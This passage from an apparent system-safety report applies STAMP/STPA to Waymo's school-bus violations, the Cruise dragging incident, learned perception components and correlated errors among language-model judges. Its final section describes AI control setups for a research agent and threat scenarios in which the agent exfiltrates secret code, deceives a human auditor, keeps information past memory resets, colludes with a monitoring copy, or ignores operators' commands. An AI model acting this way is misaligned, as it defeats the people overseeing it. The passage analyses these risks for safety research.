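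Another possible explanation is that the agent had a poor view of the bus. The NTSB's account does not describe what was on the agent's screen. The three cars that drove beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo car, and may have blocked the view for a moment. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so an agent who saw a frozen picture or looked only briefly could miss them. The agent may also have seen other drivers go past and assumed that the bus was not loading. These are only hypotheses, but each would call for a different remedy: a better question, a better picture, or training agents to ignore what other drivers do.

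It is also unclear why the car acted on the agent's answer. In 2024 Waymo said that its cars do not rely solely on what an agent tells them. This car had stopped and sent the agent a question, which suggests that its software had detected some sign that the signals were active. Perhaps its sensors detected the stop arms and the software gave the agent's answer priority, in which case engineers should change that rule. If the sensors missed the arms, the agent's answer was the only remaining safeguard.

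A "No" to this question deserves more suspicion than a "Yes", because a wrong "No" is much more dangerous and because the car sends the question only after stopping for something that looks like a school bus. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars send the question at 1,000 buses, of which 900 have active signals, and that agents answer wrongly 1% of the time. They would answer "No" wrongly at 9 buses and correctly at 99, so one "No" in 12 would be wrong.

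Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car moves. The share of wrong releases would fall to about 1 in 1,100 if the two agents erred independently, but only to about 1 in 70 at THERP's moderate level of dependence. Two people looking at the same unclear picture are unlikely to err independently. A stronger safeguard would be to make the car wait until its own sensors confirm that the stop arms have folded away. But a bus that broke down with its arms out could then hold the car indefinitely, so somebody would still need the authority to make an exception.

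### How Waymo fixed one cause

The January incident came two months after Waymo finished installing a fix for this kind of violation. The chronology below combines Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), with the Austin school district's counts, reported in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

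| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys its 20 August software release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; later identified as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November | The Austin district asks Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours |
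| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation in Austin that school year |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | The agent answers "No" |
| 14 January | Another car passes a bus; the district puts the total at 24 by mid-January |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles |

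The original defect, as Waymo explains it, is a good example of an unsafe interaction. Waymo's cars have long had features that keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of its way. The features had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed.

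The fix stopped the software from putting this goal above waiting for the bus. That removed one reason a car might pass a bus, but there are others. On 12 January the car stopped, asked for help and moved after receiving the wrong answer, "No". An engineer testing whether the August defect was gone could have approved the new software without testing what the car does after a wrong answer.

There were earlier signs of other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, and the August release cannot explain any that happened before it. In Austin, the district had documented 19 violations by its November letter, but Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the defect, so Waymo's count leaves out at least seven of the district's cases.

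### How the recall loop checked its own fix

A recall is also a control loop. The company finds a defect, changes the product and then needs feedback on whether the change worked. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer has to persuade owners to bring their cars to a garage, so it makes sense to track how many have been repaired. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles and had updated them before it filed the recall. The repair count was therefore complete on the day the recall began, but it showed only that the cars had the new software, not whether the change worked.

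Waymo did more than install the fix. The report says the fix passed validation, and the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

The feedback from Austin was less reassuring. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout lasted until the 17th. The 1 December citation came after the rollout ended, so a pending update cannot explain it. Waymo's recall report, filed nine days later, lists related citations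 only up to 14 November. The December case may have had a different cause. If so, the report described its defect correctly, but students were still exposed to the hazard.

NHTSA asked Waymo about the possible role of remote assistance in the first question of *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), a letter of 3 December. The question covered the criteria by which a car or an agent decides that the car may proceed. NHTSA also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface, and requested video of any assistance during an incident. This was the right question, and it came 40 days before the agent in Michigan answered "No", but Waymo had until 20 January to reply, eight days after the incident.

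The regulator depended heavily on outsiders for information. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), which opened the first investigation, cites media reports as the reason. A car in Atlanta had come out of a side street and turned left around the front of a bus, close to students getting off. NHTSA estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the system, about a third fewer than Waymo later recalled.

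Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA ended a 14-month investigation of Waymo in July 2025, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the data. But in the school bus case, the agency has returned to check whether the remedy worked.

### What the new investigation can show

The investigation of 6 November 2026 is a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it wants to find out why. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, adds that the agency marks the total as confidential and lists only eight citations from the Austin district.

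Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, that does not prove the fix failed, because the period after it was longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the following 18 school weeks. More than half would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.4. The count also depends on how many cars were on the road and how many buses had cameras.

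Austin's figures show that the fix did not eliminate the violations, but the numbers are too small to show whether it reduced them. The district counted 19 violations from the start of the school year to its letter of 20 November, and five more by mid-January. That is a slower pace, but the later weeks included the winter holiday.

Waymo responds in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Both statements could be true, since the November fix may have left other causes in place that Waymo may have dealt with by the spring. But the period without citations includes the school summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

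### Should the cars have stayed away from school buses?

While engineers look for the cause of a hazard, fleet managers can keep cars out of the situations where it arises. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused.

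Waymo responded differently when its cars later drove into closed construction zones. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, according to the June recall report (NHTSA, 2026). The company began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. After an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio in April, Waymo also removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas, Head Topics reports.

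The case against the district's request is that passengers would have travelled in other cars, whose drivers also pass school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. Suspending the service for more than eight hours a day would also have been a severe restriction for a problem that had not injured anyone. But Waymo could instead have routed cars away from streets with bus stops at those times, or had them wait until a bus drove off, regardless of what an agent answered.

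The district had little power to compel Waymo. It issued $300 tickets, which for 24 violations would come to $7,200, a trivial cost to a company offering hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The tickets mattered more as feedback, since Waymo and NHTSA learned from them about violations after the fix.

### When many cars ask at once

One agent can help many cars if they need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In its account of the outage, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion.

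Suppose a service has 1,000 cars and 20 agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can answer 40 questions a minute. If each car asks once an hour at a random time, about 17 questions arrive each minute and the wait is short. If all 1,000 cars stop at dark traffic signals together, the last one waits 25 minutes for an answer, and it may have to ask again at the next junction. A staffing plan based on the ordinary rate assumes that cars run into trouble independently. The same assumption made the two shut-off channels on the chemical tank look safer than they were.

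Stopping is usually safe for a single car, but a fleet that stops can create a different hazard by blocking streets. Head Topics reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. The article misdescribes the January question, so those figures need confirmation. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars would then send agents fewer questions, including fewer unnecessary ones. This would also return more decisions to the software, so Waymo needs to know how often the agents' confirmations were preventing mistakes. With the school buses, however, the agent's confirmation was itself the mistake.

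### Moving after a collision

In an older case, a driverless car moved after a collision without waiting for a person. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

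Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible because it clears the road. Here the car's process model was wrong, because the car did not detect that a person was trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

Control also failed at a higher level, between Cruise and its regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. False information from a company gives the regulator an inaccurate process model, which prevents it from correcting the company's. General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

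Remote assistance had a more useful role when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), she had run out from between queuing vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her, then stopped in its lane almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

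An agent who checked before the car moved could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But if the car's cameras cannot show what is underneath it, an agent might allow the car to move, as the Cruise software did.

### Can a safer service still have inadequate control?

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The 92% is the same claim as the "twelve times fewer" in Peña's statements. By November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

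Waymo made these comparisons itself, but NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the conclusion that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo employees have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal, and the insurer Swiss Re worked with the company on a study of insurance claims, with similar results. An analysis by an independent group with full access to the driving data would be more convincing. Still, the reported differences are large enough that moderate errors in estimating the human rate would not eliminate them.

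Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers are involved in somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had only just passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, so even a record of no deaths by then would have been weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers.

Crash rates also don't reflect the school bus problem, since no car hit anyone while passing a bus. Austin and Atlanta had together recorded 30 violations by mid-January. If each pass carries the same risk, 30 passes without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to about one in ten per pass. The true risk is probably far lower, because the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed, but 30 passes are too few to establish that.

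Comparing robotaxis with human drivers helps in deciding whether to allow the service. If robotaxis injure far fewer people per mile, banning them for passing school buses could increase total harm. The comparison is less useful for judging whether a known flaw is acceptable. Each human driver who passes a bus makes a separate decision, whereas Waymo's August release changed the behaviour of the whole fleet. The same central control let Waymo update every car within 12 days, which no regulator could do with human drivers. It is therefore reasonable to expect Waymo to do more than beat the human average.

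The claim that Waymo's cars now do better than people around school buses should be judged by violations per stopped bus rather than crashes per mile, the rate Waymo usually publishes. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but outsiders cannot calculate the rate because the total number of incidents is still confidential.

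## Can a learned component be treated as a controller?

The Waymo software release that caused cars to pass school buses had changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. In most automated cars, a learned component makes these predictions, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Learned components also find pedestrians in camera images and, in some cars, choose how to steer.

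When a controller in STAMP is conventional software, engineers can inspect its control algorithm and process model and check them against requirements. On the metro train, they can read the rule that opens the doors and see that it depends on whether the train is moving. A neural network that finds pedestrians consists of millions of numbers adjusted during training. No engineer decided what any of those numbers means, and nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers collected pictures, annotators marked the people in them, and a formula called the objective guided the training by scoring the network's answers. The data and the objective take the place of a specification.

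This makes it hard to say when the component has failed. Suppose the company requires the network to find 99.5% of the pedestrians in a test, and it finds 99.6%. When it later overlooks someone, it may still be within its specification, which allows one miss in 200. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an objective function combines many dangerous situations without spelling them out. Training can make an unsafe output less likely but cannot guarantee that it never occurs.

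A pedestrian detector is closer to a sensor than to a controller, because it supplies part of the driving system's process model. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is a controller, but engineers cannot read its control algorithm or its process model.

### The case for keeping the model

STAMP has always included human controllers, whose mental models nobody can inspect. An analyst can still ask what a pilot needs to know, which instruments show it and what happens if the pilot is wrong. The same questions make sense for a network. The analogy is limited because investigators can interview a pilot, and because people roughly know what other people tend to overlook, whereas a network may miss a person whom any driver would see.

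Dobbe argues that the four conditions for control apply to AI systems, and uses them to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities whose decisions were informed by a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards. The analysis explains why the errors did so much harm, and leads to the constraint that the authorities must not penalise a family that has no proper way to appeal. But it would be much the same if officials had written the risk rules by hand, and it gives no way to predict which families a learned system would misjudge next.

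The control model is more useful when it includes training. Engineers choose data, train a component, test it, release it and use what they learn to change it. This is a control loop with people as the controllers. Dobbe describes how such a loop can go wrong in predictive policing. Police use a model's predictions to send officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the officers make more arrests there, and the arrests become data for the next model. Correcting the model's formula does not break this loop, because the biased feedback comes from outside the model.

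*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems: a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses without a person in the loop, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It found that the steps of STPA still apply but need adapting, to a different extent for each system. The linear regression is a learned component, but engineers can read its few coefficients, and a doctor makes the final decision. The insulin algorithm is harder to inspect and acts directly on the patient. The three cases show that the analysis is feasible, but not that it finds more hazards than another method would.

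*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They thought that STPA and an older method based on component failures could give their work a suitable structure, but saw difficulties in fitting either into a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and only two of the 30 were engineers.

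### The case for new steps

Some researchers think that ordinary STPA leaves too much to the analyst when a system changes itself. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its settings. In the paper's water heater example, the managed system keeps the water at the right temperature, while the managing system measures how fast water flows in and adjusts how strongly the heater responds. If the managing system detects a change in flow too late, it may choose the wrong setting, and the water may overheat even though the heater follows its settings exactly.

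Diemert and Weber add a step to STPA in which the analyst classifies each kind of change. The class determines what else the analyst has to consider:

| Type | What the managing system does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes changes that do not affect safety functions | Its monitoring slows down a safety function |
| I | Chooses from settings that are safe in all conditions | It applies a setting that is not on the list |
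| II | Chooses from settings that are safe only in certain conditions | Its information about the conditions is late or wrong |
| III | Creates new settings and checks them during operation | It does not switch to a safe fallback in time, or its goals conflict |

Diemert and Weber tried the method on the heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, for which they found 45 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, a sensor on the vehicle slows down. The managing system wrongly estimates how accuracy falls with speed, so it makes the vehicle travel too fast and the measurements become unreliable. They did not test whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA, or whether different analysts would get the same results.

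For most learned components in cars, engineers collect driving data, train a new version and send it to the fleet. The components do not retrain themselves on the road, so the company is the managing system. A newly trained network resembles a Type III change, because nobody could have listed it as safe in advance. The company has an advantage over the underwater vehicle because it can test the new version before using it.

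*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that combine STPA with machine learning. Only two modelled how developers built the system as well as how it operated, and none looked inside the learned component. The paper therefore proposes DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data or simulations, training, evaluation and deployment, and models the layers of the network.

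DeepSTPA was applied to emergency braking trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. Ordinary STPA can identify that the component might not give the right braking signal. DeepSTPA traces that failure to developers leaving something out of the reward, such as a secondary goal, or choosing unsuitable training settings.

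The development loops are a clear improvement because they lead to people who can change something. Treating the layers as controllers is less convincing. One of the "unsafe control actions" is that a layer processes too large a patch of the picture at once. This may cause errors, but it is a design choice, not a command given in a particular context. The resulting requirements, such as varying the training data, are good engineering advice, but they are hard to test the way a tester can check the train doors. Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA, their own method, as more comprehensive than STPA, but also more costly and complex.

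### From a missed child to a labelling rule

A hypothetical example shows how far an analyst can trace a missed detection. A robotaxi is driving at 25 mph past a row of parked cars. A child is walking behind them, with only her head and shoulders visible above the bonnets, and the robotaxi doesn't detect her until she steps out 10 metres ahead. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 18 mph. Her head was already visible three seconds before she stepped out, when the robotaxi was more than 40 metres away.

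The unsafe control action is that the automated driving system does not brake while a child is walking into its path from behind parked cars. The system's process model shows a clear road because the perception component has detected no pedestrian, even though the camera is working and the child's head is clearly visible in the image.

The analyst's next step is to ask what training taught the detector, because asking for a better one tells engineers very little. Suppose the company's labelling rule told annotators to mark a pedestrian only if at least half of the body was visible. The rule had a sensible purpose, since annotators disagreed about how to mark people they could barely see. But the training objective counted every detection without a matching label as an error. Training therefore discouraged the network from detecting a pedestrian whose head was just visible above a car bonnet,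 and the network correctly learned the labelling rule.

Testing did not reveal the problem because annotators had labelled the test pictures under the same rule. The update process did not reveal it either. The cars sent back pictures in which the network was unsure, but here it was confident that the road was clear. The analyst can now write unsafe control actions for the people who built the component:

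| Controller | Unsafe control action | New constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling managers | Tell annotators to leave out people who are less than half visible | Annotators must mark every visible person and record how much of the body is hidden |
| Test engineers | Approve a network without testing it on partly hidden people | Test reports must give a separate result for partly hidden people |
| Data engineers | Do not collect pictures in which the network was confident and wrong | Cars must also send back pictures when they first detect a pedestrian within stopping distance |
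| Release managers | Release an update that misses more partly hidden people than the old version | An update must not do worse on any group the analysis has identified as critical |

The last constraint is necessary because an average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the test contains 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them partly hidden. The old network finds 98% of the fully visible people and 80% of the partly hidden ones. The new one finds 99% and 50%. The overall detection rate rises from 97.6% to 98.0%, but the new network misses 100 partly hidden people instead of 40.

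In a real investigation, the labelling rule would be one of several possible causes. The training data might also have included too few children or too few parked cars. Engineers can test these explanations by changing the labels, retraining the network several times and comparing the results. Investigators can't do this with a human operator, so in this respect a learned component is easier to study than a person.

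### Do slips, mistakes and violations fit machines?

Reason's classes of human error depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear whether a network intends anything. A slip is an action that departs from what the person intended. When a pedestrian detector wrongly reports a clear road, it has no separate intention to compare with the report. The term fits better if a program records a plan to take the left lane and then issues a command for the right one. Even then, engineers would learn more by looking for the fault between the plan and the command than by calling it a slip.

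Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly nine times out of ten and wrongly on the tenth. That error may look like a human slip. The remedy is to ask the model several times or reduce the randomness, whereas a person who slips may need a better control panel.

The concept of a mistake is easier to apply to automated systems. A mistake presupposes a goal, a belief about the situation and a plan that follows from them. An automated driving system with an explicit process model has rough equivalents of all three. In the example, an investigator would find a destination, a road marked as clear and a decision to continue in the system's records, and could see that it acted consistently on wrong information. With a network that turns images directly into steering, investigators would have to guess the equivalent of a belief from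 its behaviour.

In Reason's sense, a violation requires that someone knows a rule, could follow it and chooses not to. The Waymo cars broke Texas law when they passed school buses, but the passes that the August release caused were not violations in this sense. The engineers who changed the software did not intend that result, so they made a mistake rather than committing a violation. "Violation" may better describe what AI agents do when they receive rules in plain language, restate them and then break them.

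The classes are still useful for the people around the machine, which is where Qi and colleagues place human error. An annotator who means to click "pedestrian" but clicks "cyclist" makes a slip, and one who forgets to mark the last person in a crowd has a lapse. The manager who wrote the half-visible rule made a mistake. Annotators who skip a required second check to meet a quota commit a violation. Any of these can leave the same gap in the training data.

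### How much does a second model help?

A company might try to catch the errors of one model by having another check it. The value of the check depends on how often both are wrong about the same thing. If each model errs with probability N, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that the second errs when the first has erred is:

> ρ + (1 − ρ)N

This equals N when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is complete. THERP's dependence equations for human operators have the same form, with "high dependence" corresponding to ρ = 1/2.

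*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each wrong about 8% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, slightly above high dependence. By the formula, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, so a second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if it were independent. Two models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, close to the 7.4 times that the formula gives.

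Each added model helps less than the one before. By a common estimate, *n* models are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between them, which gives 1.41 for these three. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was worth only about two independent votes.

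In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagree about such sentences. But models also make the same errors where answers are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

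Buying the models from different companies does not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that errors were more alike when two models had the same developer or a similar design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but a checker that makes different errors is of limited use if it makes too many. A majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

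Identical copies are the extreme case. Given the same input and no randomness, two copies with the same weights produce the same output, so the second repeats every error of the first. THERP classes this as complete dependence. In practice, copies may receive slightly different images or choose words at random, so a second copy can catch some errors that vary between runs, but it is unlikely to catch errors built in by training. The nearest measurements are for related models, not copies. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.39 between two small models trained with different random seeds, so retraining a model creates some variety that copying it does not.

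These measurements all concern language models, so they don't show how often two pedestrian detectors would miss the same child. But detectors probably come to share errors in a similar way. A second network trained on pictures labelled under the half-visible rule would tend to miss her too, as would every other car in the fleet. A better check would be a laser scanner with a rule to slow down for anything moving towards the road, because that rule does not depend on the labels. Bad weather or a blocked view could still cause both the camera and the scanner to miss her.

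### Standards for hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. It would not cover a hazard that arises when the camera works but the network has correctly learned a bad rule. Three newer documents address this gap.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from an inadequate specification, from limits on what a function can do, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer must look for conditions that trigger these hazards, such as a child partly hidden by parked cars. It can improve the function or restrict where the car drives. It must also test the hazardous scenarios it knows about, provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, and keep watching for new ones after release.

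ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. Manufacturers who follow it set safety requirements for AI components and manage data sets through a separate life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. Under this approach, the company would have to justify its labelling rule as a safety decision.

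UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers autonomous products, including cars without a human driver. Its third edition, from 2023, requires the company to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and to have it assessed independently. The company must also track measurements that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold. For the robotaxi, it could track how often the car first detects a pedestrian who is already within its stopping distance.

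None of the three sets a minimum detection rate for pedestrians, which is reasonable because the rate a car needs depends on its speed, streets and other sensors. But this means that compliance depends on the quality of the company's argument and its reviewers. If the company and reviewers both overlook partly hidden children, the car can be unsafe even though its documents are complete.

STPA can supply some of the scenarios that such an argument needs. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (2026), by Zhong, Fang and colleagues at the carmaker BYD, combines STPA with the risk ratings used under ISO 26262. They rate each unsafe control action by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well people could still avoid the harm. The ratings help engineers decide which causes to investigate first. In a robotaxi, engineers can't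 rely much on people avoiding the harm, because there is no driver to brake and the child may have less than a second to get out of the way.

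## Do the models work for frontier AI agents?

The robotaxi's pedestrian detector has one narrow task, whereas an AI agent is a program built on a language model that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, such as searching files, writing code and running it. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use agents in their own research. These agents can change the company's code, and sometimes the tests and monitors that check their work.

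Three analyses since 2025 have applied STAMP or its methods to the risk of losing control of frontier AI agents. In July and August 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident with which those analyses can be compared.

### When is control lost?

AI researchers use "loss of control" in several senses. Some mean that an AI system escapes everyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Others mean that people gradually come to depend on AI and stop supervising it. Researchers also differ on whether loss of control is a harm in itself or a hazard that may lead to harm.

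*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a definition from STAMP that is meant to relate these senses to each other. Control is lost when a system that has controls starts operating outside its safety constraints. An analyst can then ask which constraint was violated and which controller should have enforced it. The drawback is that the definition is broad enough to include the English chemical reactor, whose operators easily regained control once it was empty.

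*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control more narrowly, for AI that a company uses internally. Control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition includes a time limit, and it can serve as a hazard in STPA because it describes a state of the system.

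Barrett and colleagues sort the possible causes by the part of the control loop where they arise:

| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| People's rules for acting | Nobody has set a constraint. The company depends on the AI too much to switch it off. Managers drop a constraint because nothing has gone wrong yet. People decide more slowly than the AI acts. |
| People's process model | They misjudge the AI's aims or abilities. The AI behaves well in tests and differently in use. |
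| The AI system | It does not carry out some commands, because training gave it other aims or priorities, or because it predicts that obeying would cause harm. |
| Feedback | Information is missing, late or false, possibly because the AI supplied it. |

Much of the first row could describe Moerdijk. The third row is less familiar, and it includes a case that the STAMP definition of losing control does not cover. Suppose an AI system understands a plant better than its operators do and ignores a command that would break a safety constraint. The plant stays within its constraints, so by this definition nobody has lost control, even though the AI does not obey its operators. An analyst who cares about this has to write a separate constraint requiring the AI to carry out certain commands, such as an order to stop.

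The worked example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Staff adjust the agent and check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, they add a search term and the agent becomes worse at detecting other threats. Staff who expected the new term only to add a few flags may not look for this. As a second source of feedback, they can compare the flags with plots they learn about elsewhere.

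The table of causes is essentially a checklist for the last step of STPA, and nobody has yet tested whether analysts who use it find more causes. It covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and only while the system is operating. Barrett and colleagues exclude groups of agents and AI that modifies itself, and they leave open whether their framework can be used for much more capable AI.

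### An agent that might steal code

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a more specific case, an agent that does research inside an AI company. Korbak and colleagues had published a sketch of a safety case for this agent. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for autonomous products. The agent has access to secret code, and nobody knows whether to trust it, so the safeguards have to work even if it is trying to deceive the company.

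In the sketch, a weaker but trusted model rates how suspicious the agent's work looks. A second copy of the agent also rates the work, although it might collude with the original. Suspicious work can go to a human auditor, or to the trusted model for rewriting. The system clears the agent's memory so that the agent can't build up a plan over several tasks, and a safety team can shut everything down.

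Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one of each: the company loses intellectual property because the agent sends sensitive data outside. From a table of unsafe control actions, he developed four into loss scenarios:

- The safety team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent. It believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and it has no authority to overrule the research managers.
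- The command to clear the agent's memory does not fully work, and nothing checks that it did.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a harmful piece of work is safe.
- The agent retains information from one task to the next in a place that the memory reset does not cover.

The analysis identified factors that the safety case would need to address to give stronger assurance. The comparison is weak because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same factors. STPA analysts at the fertiliser plant, by contrast, checked their results against a complete HAZOP and a real fire.

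The scenarios still help show what the AI companies' usual methods leave out. By early 2025 the companies' safety frameworks described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic procedure. The frameworks relied heavily on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which cannot reveal that the safety team lacks the authority to stop the model.

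Mylius recommends that a company without a structured method try STPA on one threat, with one or two people, and record the hours spent and the new scenarios found. He cites Google's pilot as a precedent, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start. A pilot would also fix the main limitation of Mylius's own analysis, which took its control structure from a paper rather than a working company.

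### What the public documents leave out

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a whole organisation, a generic AI company that lets coding agents work on its own software. It reconstructs this company from published safety frameworks, risk reports, model documentation and laws. The first of its three methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback in an early description of how a system should operate.

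The reconstructed control structure has 15 controllers and 21 rows, each of which links a control action to the controller that takes it, the process it affects and the feedback that comes back. Across these rows, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found about 50 points where the public description was incomplete or raised a question of consistency. Most of the detail in the documents concerned technical safeguards such as access controls and monitoring. Responsibilities higher up were much vaguer, and four control actions had no named executor:

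- maintaining the policy on what the agents may access
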